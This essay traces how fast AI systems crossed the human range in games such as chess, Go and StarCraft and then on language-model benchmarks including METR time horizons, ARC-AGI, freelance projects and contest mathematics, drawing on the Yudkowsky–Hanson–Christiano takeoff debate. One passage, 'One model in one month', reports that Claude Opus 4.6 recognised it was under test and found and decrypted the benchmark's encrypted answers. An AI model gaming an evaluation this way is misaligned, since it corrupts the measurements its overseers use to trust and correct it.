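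StarCraft, released in 1998, is a video game of war and economic management in which both sides act at once. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020, AI Impacts) estimates that programs took 20 or 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level. The starting point comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won all five games against Grzegorz Komincz, who had placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit. They played the sequel, StarCraft II, so the 1998 and 2018 dates are for different games.

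Scientific American reported that critics called AlphaStar's 2018 matches unfair. One problem is that a program that can give commands faster than any human has an advantage unrelated to strategy. In 2019, after 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft II's top league, but HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* estimated that between 50 and 100 people could still beat it. The 20 years therefore don't extend to the top of the human range.

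Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives a crossing time of three years. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses from 1,000 categories for each one. The untrained human level was the median score of five people, the researchers and some friends, who got between 74% and 89% right with a median of 81%. The program AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The top of the human range was 94.9%, scored by the better of two people who had practised on the categories, and a program reached 95.5% in 2015. Getting from early image classifiers to AlexNet had taken more than 14 years.

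Both ends of that range depend on the scores of a handful of people. If the weakest of the five had set the start, the 2011 contest winner, with 26% errors, would have matched them, and the crossing would have taken four years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent follow-up, treated 5.1% errors as the average human's score and required half that before calling a program superhuman. This moves the crossing to between 2013 and 2017 but hardly changes its length. A good score on the collection also didn't mean that a model matched people in practical use, where people still recognised objects better, according to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*.

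The same follow-up covers limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A program was better than the average player by 1997, and another became practically unbeatable in 2015, 18 years later. The crossing took ten years if it ended in 2007, when a program beat a team of six professionals. Grace estimated that backgammon took about two decades.

| Activity | Weak human level | Top human level | Years |
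|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 (level with the champion) | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional only) | about 20 |
| Limit hold'em | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 (practised human) | 3 |

Years of practice, as well as general ability, make these ranges wide, and the choice of games may widen them further. A reader of Grace's 2015 essay suggested that people compete at games like chess because practice makes such a difference to how well they play. Almost nobody practises sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, the one activity in the table where machines crossed the human range in a few years. Grace had also noticed that machines tended to cross the range quickly on easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple board games.

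### AlphaGo and the week in January

Go programs finished crossing the human range very differently from chess programs, which had climbed steadily. Since 2006 the best Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out thousands of partly random games from it and counting how often they end in a win. This made them strong amateurs. Top professionals could still beat them after giving them a handicap of three stones, which are extra pieces placed before play begins, according to notes from the University of Alberta.

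AlphaGo kept the search and added two neural networks. One learned from expert games to suggest moves to examine, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, a single-machine version won all but one of 500 games against the best other programs in DeepMind's tests, and AlphaGo also beat them when they began with four free moves. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none, though Fan won two of five faster games. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board before. Silver, Huang and colleagues called it a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away" in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*.

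In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extrapolated Go programs' improvement of about one dan a year and expected them to need roughly a decade from 2014 to beat the world champion. But the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend as it stood in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It soon improved on that margin. According to a match record at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, an improved version won all 60 fast games it played online around New Year 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie three games to none.

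While the Lee match was still going on, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that AI is nearly always either far stupider or far smarter than a given human, and spends little time in between. He wrote that programs had been roughly as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, so it would have been an odd coincidence for AlphaGo to be exactly level with Lee when they played. Yudkowsky had tweeted that a score of three games to two, either way, would surprise him most.

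Nobody tested AlphaGo against a top player in January 2016, so the week is a guess, but DeepMind's later ratings allow a rough check. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, a gain of 595 points in about 22 weeks, or 27 points a week. A player rated 27 points above an opponent wins only about 54% of their games. If "roughly as good" means winning between 36% and 64% of games against the champion, the band is 200 points wide, and AlphaGo would have taken about seven weeks to cross it at this average pace. If it means winning between a quarter and three-quarters of games, the crossing would have taken about fifteen weeks. These estimates are loose, because the true pace was probably uneven and DeepMind's testers gave each program only five seconds a move, but they suggest that a week is too short.

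Lee's one win, in the fourth game, affected Yudkowsky's view more than any rating did. He added a note to his post saying that AlphaGo's loss at least partly invalidated it. He used "Kasparov Window" to mean machine play that is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a human to understand and sometimes defeat, and wrote that this window might be wider than he had thought. In chess, the window lasted about nine years, counting from Deep Blue's win to Rybka's rating.

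### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. Training starts with a neural network whose internal settings are random, so its first moves are random too. For any position, the network gives a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v* that forecasts the winner. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves the program has seldom tried. It ends when it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.

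The program then counts how many simulations went through each move and converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities, *p*. The program picks its moves from π, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1.

The training step adjusts the network's settings, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

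(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first part of the loss grows when the network misjudges the winner. The middle part is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The last part penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising the games it has seen. After training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, the network can find without a search roughly what it previously needed a search to find. A search using the improved network finds even better moves, which become the next training material. Silver and Hassabis (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge no longer limits such a program, because at every stage it learns from the strongest player available, which is itself.

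After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of the game. After 36 hours it surpassed the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the version that had won all 60 online games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

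During the Lee match, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis guessed that learning Go from scratch would take "a few months or so", in an interview quoted in the discussion thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo Zero took three days, but in that time it played 4.9 million games, about 68,000 an hour. A person who played ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. This speed also required a lot of computing. OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so knowing the method would not have been enough for a laboratory to do the same thing in 2012.

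### What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano made of it

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky said he thought the result supported his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He recalled that Hanson had doubted that an AI's overall design matters much compared with the knowledge people build up about each subject and the specialised components that companies make and trade. Yudkowsky had replied that humans seemed to have gained a lot from having a better design than chimpanzees. Hanson saw this as a one-time gain that came from the ability to pass on culture.

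AlphaGo Zero discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better for it. DeepMind built it without parts from other companies, and it was far ahead of other Go programs. Yudkowsky was also struck by the speed of progress. In two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to being so strong that DeepMind stopped working on the game, and no program had to improve its own design along the way. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. Still, he thought that if progress was going to be slow and piecemeal even for AI with humanlike generality, less general AI should not have advanced like this.

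In a comment on a post by the economist Caplan (2017), he wrote that he had lost a multi-thousand-dollar bet against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol. He later described this as losing money "betting against the speed of its capability gains", because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. That reading is fair if he and Hanson stood at two ends of a single spectrum. The bet also shows how little his picture of a narrow human range could forecast. It implied that the match would probably be lopsided, but he still bet on the wrong player.

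Hanson replied that he had never doubted that an economy built on AI could grow faster than today's. He asked whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to it. Most real software is a complicated combination of simple tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. He thought the informative evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both broad and capable.

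A reader objected that the result must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky. Hanson compared it to a large terrorist attack. The attack makes it seem that attacks have become more frequent, but every quiet day before it was evidence that they had become less frequent, and the evidence may cancel out over the whole history.

He was right that AlphaGo Zero was narrow. Its method needs exact rules, a full view of the board, a clear winner and the ability to play millions of games without real-world consequences, and few jobs meet those conditions. But he also estimated that at past rates of progress it might take centuries to reach AI as broad as the world economy. That estimate now looks poor, since single language models handle many kinds of work. The method also turned out to apply more widely than his comparison with sorting lists suggests. A version of it had reached a chess rating just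 below 3,500 by the end of 2017, and developers later used reinforcement learning to improve language models.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection in a 2021 discussion of AI forecasts with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He thought people had exaggerated the jump. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is the difference in strength that one handicap stone makes up for. By 2012 they were at 4 or 5 dan amateur. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from using more computing during play, so the improvement was close to the trend. The step from Fan to Lee was not large either, since the best professional is only one or two stones above an ordinary one.

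Christiano granted that the later self-taught system was different. It gained about eight more stones, and he estimated that it was six years ahead of schedule after allowing for computing. Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure. He said chess progress might also look odd if measured in pawn handicaps, and he suspected that somebody had searched for a measure that made past progress look smooth in hindsight. He thought it was an enormous leap to go from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years. Christiano answered that the graph dated from before AlphaGo and that his stones were really Elo differences.

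He then redid the calculation in Elo points, and the result was worse for his position. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the self-taught system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, which left seven to nine. He then settled on about ten as his best guess without explaining the increase, and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". In the end, neither of them disputed that the AlphaGo programs were roughly a decade ahead of the earlier trend.

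They still disagreed about why the gap existed. Christiano thought it was because hardly anyone had been trying. DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into a Go program before, and he expected such jumps to become rarer as a technology attracts serious money. He conceded that AI research done by AI would be extremely fast if it went the way AlphaZero had. The opposing argument, which Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes, is that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI and broke the trend anyway, so having nearly all the ingredients doesn't give a program nearly all the ability. Both explanations can be true of Go, because a small new idea can produce a large jump in a field where nobody had yet spent the money to exploit it.

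By the same figures, if the final system stood 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, the version that beat Lee stood about 1,750 points above it. At 200 points a year, Go programs would have reached that level in about 2021. AlphaGo therefore reached it about five years sooner, after Go programs had already spent nearly three decades crossing the human range.

### Three clocks

The participants were timing different things. For Go, the answers range from a day and a half to more than 30 years:

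| Clock | What it times in Go | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | AlphaGo Zero, from random moves to passing the version that beat Lee | 36 hours |
| Last stretch | The AlphaGo programs, from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee | 5 months |
| Calendar time for the field | All Go programs, from beginner level to beyond the best human | more than 30 years |

Yudkowsky compared AlphaGo Zero's three days of training with the centuries that people took to learn Go. But the program did not obviously need fewer games than humanity did, because Silver and Schrittwieser's team put the human tradition at millions of games too. Yudkowsky's "week in late January" and his two years from never threatening a professional to overwhelming superiority both cover only the last part of the climb to superhuman play. Grace timed the whole field's progress, starting from beginner level. Christiano also looked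 at the whole field, but he measured its yearly rate of progress and asked how far AlphaGo had departed from it. Hanson didn't think any of these measures mattered much, because they all covered a single game.

If the narrow-range claim is about how quickly machines cross the human range, the crossing must be measured in calendar time. Training time would be a fair substitute only if the same training run that first brought a machine up to the weakest human level also carried it past the strongest. That did not happen in Go, where weaker programs had been beating amateurs for decades before AlphaGo Zero began training from random play.

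The time a program takes to get from professional strength to the top is a poor substitute for the time it takes to cross the whole human range. Go programs also covered that last stretch unusually quickly, so Go alone gives a misleading idea of how fast machines usually do it. In limit hold'em, eight years passed between a program's win over six professionals and a program nobody could beat. In StarCraft, AlphaStar beat professionals in 2018, but dozens of human players were still better than it the next year.

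By the measure of time that matters, then, game-playing programs crossed the human range slowly, and the time reading was wrong about them. A defender can use Hanson's argument that a game is weak evidence about general ability, but then AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are weak evidence too. Grace offered a better reason for caution in 2015. Much of the progress in chess and Go may have come from faster hardware, while general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more training data, which need not arrive at the same pace. But she also pointed out that a general system made of many skills, each passing through the human range at its own time, would not suddenly cross it as a whole.

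AlphaGo Zero supports the engineering reading fairly well. After three hours of training it played like a beginner, and after 36 it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Engineers changed nothing in between, so all the improvement came from practice. This is close to what Yudkowsky had written about the village idiot and Einstein. It also fits Grace's analogy of a yard of rocket cars, since the design that made such fast improvement possible came almost half a century after the first Go program, in 1968. The results also fit the room reading. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was more than 1,400 points above that of the version that beat Lee, and by 2020 the best chess program was rated 3,558, almost 700 points above the highest rating any human has reached.

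## How long have language models stayed within the human range, and at which tasks?

Chess ratings put a beginner and a world champion on one scale, so it is fairly easy to tell when programs passed each. Language models do too many kinds of work for one rating to cover, so researchers compare them with people on separate tests, each with its own group of humans, and the results vary a great deal. In professional work, the best models of December 2026 are still within the human range, nearly four years after GPT-4 entered it. At some puzzles that ordinary people solve without training, models were below the whole human range as recently as March 2026.

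### GPT-3 and GPT-4

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it tested whether readers could tell the model's short news articles from ones written by people. Readers were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so GPT-3 could write a couple of hundred words about as convincingly as a journalist. But it could do very little that takes a person longer. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a record kept by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person nine seconds.

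OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in roughly the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5, from the year before, had scored in the bottom tenth, so the reported scores implied a jump across most of the human range in a single year. Eric Martínez disputed the comparison in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), because OpenAI's comparison group probably included many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. He estimated that, among people who had passed, GPT-4 ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work.

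Forecasting gives a better comparison over several years, because later events show who was right. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench, which asks people and models for the probability of events that have not yet happened. At first the median forecast from members of the public beat every language model. By October 2025 the best models had overtaken the public, but not the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 on average squared error, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. A straight-line projection had models matching the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the November 2026 estimate is right, models would have taken between one and a little over two years to go from the level of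 the typical person to that of the best forecasters.

### Paid freelance projects

Exams and forecasts cover only a small part of what people do for a living. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

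Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best model's work was therefore still worse than the freelancer's on about three projects in five.

An average person would probably score close to zero on the index too, because most adults have never used architectural design software or edited a video for a client. The 2.5% in 2025 therefore didn't mean that models were worse than the weakest humans. The index compares each result with the work of one professional, so it measures models' progress through the upper part of the human range. It can't show when they pass the best humans, because even 100% would only mean that they matched the particular freelancers who did these jobs.

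People differ enormously in how much they can contribute at work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) puts the village idiot's contribution to office work at about nothing and notes that Meta's chief executive was prepared to value top AI researchers in the billions. Copies of one model are all about equally good. Patel argues that because the strongest people produce a disproportionate share of the value, comparing a model with the median worker leads people to expect too much of it at first, and will lead them to expect too little once models match the top performers. This would explain why a model that did as well as an average new lawyer in 2023 did not replace many lawyers. It is also a reason to expect that the top of the human range matters most.

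### How long a task can be

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR, which rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. They have about five years of experience on average. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is one half.

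Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

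| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week |

METR's estimates became much less certain during 2026 because it was running out of tasks that models could not do. METR (2026) acknowledged this in January, even though it had just enlarged its task collection, and in May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In January Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours,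 with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By early March she thought this guess was far too conservative.

That newest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks to METR's collection. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimated rather than measured.

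The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The individual horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow.

Equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task's difficulty for AI barely rises between about two minutes and half an hour of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes was near the start of this range, so some of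 the rapid growth after 2023 required little gain in ability. Readers raised a similar problem with Yudkowsky's drawing when they asked what its units were.

A time horizon also doesn't rank a model among people. It is based on how long skilled professionals take, and METR compares its tasks to what a new hire who doesn't know the project could do, so a person with no training would fail most of them at any length. The humans METR hired failed some too, and ErnestScribbler found that counting their failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Even so, a model with a horizon of a week has only a 50% chance of completing a job that a competent newcomer could finish in that week, and a one in eight chance of completing three such jobs in a row. Many users need better odds, and METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which are far shorter. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus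 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success, later corrected to about 12, and at just over one hour for 80%.

### Real work and judgement

AI agents do much worse on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers give to its agents, and OpenAI acknowledged that models do worse on these than on METR's original tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research jobs lasting two to four hours without human help. That puts their 50% horizon on real work somewhere near three hours, compared with around forty on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks related to running models efficiently.

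Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80% success. He estimated the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. He concluded that forecasts based on the chart badly overstate both what models can do and how fast they are improving. The comparison is limited because some of the tasks researchers give to agents may be impossible for anyone, and because Anthropic had published too little about its internal use for Naam to include it. But OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to make its agents look worse than they are.

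METR's new tests suggest a cause. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models improved on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

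METR has only a few tasks of this type, so they reveal little about how fast models are improving at them. They do show that in November 2026 a model could complete a week of software work but still lacked the judgement of the people who decide what software to write. Yudkowsky's steadily moving arrow crossed the human range in about a month, but in professional work the crossing had lasted about 45 months since GPT-4 and was still under way.

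### Puzzles that people find easy

At the other end of the range, models failed for years at tasks that almost anyone can do. The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, the solver has to work out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, an essay from March 2026, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached nearly 100% on the first version. On the second, OpenAI's models went from 3% (o3, May 2025) to 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026).

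The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn the controls and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

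Models started far below the human range and in eight months got most of the way to an ordinary person's performance. The 30-point difference between the two setups also means that whether a model looks human-level can depend on the software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves.

These results made an argument from an August 2025 essay out of date. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argued that language models are poor at learning from a few examples, because otherwise they should be able to solve ARC puzzles. Fifteen months later, they could solve them. The essay's other example is driving, which a teenager learns in under 100 hours, while Waymo's robotaxis had driven for millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow.

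Progress on common-sense questions was similar. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning, such as what happens to ice cubes left in a frying pan for a few minutes. Strong high-school students answer about three-quarters correctly. OpenAI's o1, which could do graduate-level mathematics, scored about half as high. The first models reached the students' level about a year and a half later, by March 2026. As *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* warns, developers can train models on questions of this type, so a good score may not reflect general common sense.

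In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that most people can answer but some models still get wrong. They wrote 544, in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept an original question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, would be absurd to fail, and had been failed by at least one of five models in four tries.

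Of the 18 models then tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every question family. But the same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less on visual perception than on text.

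Because the researchers selected questions that some model had got wrong, the exam makes models look worse at simple tasks than they generally are. People also miscount mugs when they are tired or bored, so 85.8% isn't necessarily below what an ordinary person would score under the same rule. The best models can do everything on the exam, but they don't do it every time. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes the same pattern in longer tasks, where successive models became much more accurate but only a little more likely to get the same result twice.

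### One model in one month

A model with an uneven profile is far above people at some tasks and below them at others at the same time, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in March 2026. While taking a test of web searching, it guessed that the question was artificial, worked out which test it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Around the same time, the programmer Kenton Varda had it play noughts and crosses on a shared online whiteboard. It drew its moves by writing its own commands to the whiteboard's software, which few people could do. It then lost the game, although an attentive child can always get at least a tie.

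By November, language models' strengths had grown and their weaknesses had shrunk, but the contrast remained. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on Humanity's First Exam, answering every question correctly in 92.4% of the test's families of very simple questions, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Two months earlier, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks. No human mathematician could match that across so many branches of the subject. Yet GPT-6 Astra did only about one freelance project in five as well as the person paid to do it.

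The average of these scores would fall somewhere in the human range, but no human has a similar profile, because anyone who can solve research problems in mathematics can also reliably count coffee mugs.

### Above the range and below it

Models passed the human range early in how much they know. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* already described them in 2025 as superhuman in stored knowledge, but suggested that this might mask a weakness in reasoning about unfamiliar things. Models are also faster than any person at the tasks they can complete, and by late 2026 they had solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

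Language models had not clearly entered the human range at learning a job. Developers release a model in a fixed state after training, so it begins each piece of work in its "first hour on the job", as the same essay puts it. It can keep notes and reread them, but the work doesn't change the model itself. Patel illustrates this limitation with a biologist he met at dinner, whose work had lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job, which may differ from one laboratory to the next. He saw the same gap in robots. People learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, but developers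 were still collecting data from a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Both essays date from 2025, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that models have since become much better at working out an unfamiliar situation within a single session. Those results don't test whether a model can get better at a particular job over several months, as the village idiot does when he settles into new work. None of the four main benchmarks would detect that kind of improvement, because METR's tasks are self-contained, the Remote Labor Index supplies the whole brief at the start, and each ARC game and exam question stands alone.

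## How fast did reasoning models cross competition mathematics and programming?

Language models improved far faster at contest problems than at professional work. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could solve fewer than two of the fifteen problems on a hard American mathematics exam for school students. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a problem about fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize since 2000. Most of the progress between the two came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

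### How checked answers train a model

Developers start with a pretrained language model and a large collection of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at each problem, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

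OpenAI has not published its exact method. In the simplest textbook version, an attempt *y* at a problem *x* changes the weights in proportion to

(*r* − *b*) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability of writing that attempt, and ∇ log *p* is the direction to move the weights that raises that probability fastest. The reward *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the average reward over all attempts at the problem. If the model makes 16 attempts and 4 succeed, *b* is 0.25. The update then pushes the weights to make each successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each failed attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.25.

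If all 16 attempts fail, *r* − *b* is zero for each and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems the model can already solve some of the time. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, but a random string of words almost never solves an equation.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because the checker grades only the answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and reported that it learned during training to recognize its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working.

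Answers in competition mathematics and programming can be checked quickly and exactly, because many contest problems have a single number as their answer and a computer can run a program against test cases in seconds. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls such problems "objectively gradable" and cites this as a reason for using them to test reasoning.

### From GPT-4o to o3

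GPT-4o did poorly on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which students can sit only after doing well in an earlier round. Entrants usually solve five or six of the fifteen problems. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o averaged 1.8 on the 2024 papers, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, averaged 6.7. With one attempt at each problem, o1 itself averaged 11.1. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 12.5, and using a trained scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9, which would place it among the top 500 students in the United States. OpenAI announced the next model, o3, in December 2024 with a score of 96.7%, or one mistake in thirty questions.

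Programming progressed just as quickly. Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests and rates the contestants on a version of the Elo scale. OpenAI simulated its contests, using problems published after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Reported | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1,258 | 62% |
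| o1 | September 2024 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o3 (early version) | February 2025 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

OpenAI's models gained 1,916 rating points on Codeforces from GPT-4o to o3, in the nine months after GPT-4o's release. Chess programs took about 49 years to climb the 2,000 points from beginner to world champion. A Codeforces point isn't worth exactly a chess point, because the two scales rate different groups of people, but on both a gap this size means the stronger player almost always wins.

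*LiveCodeBench Pro* (June 2025), a benchmark that rated models separately on each type of Codeforces contest, suggests that these ratings somewhat overstate the models' ability. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 2,235 in the site's educational rounds but 1,840 in the rounds that combine its two hardest divisions. By OpenAI's percentiles, those scores were above about 98% and 93% of contestants. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored 1,522 in an easy division and 1,055 in the combined rounds. Easy contests mostly test knowledge and logic, while the harder ones usually require an original observation.

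### Programming contests

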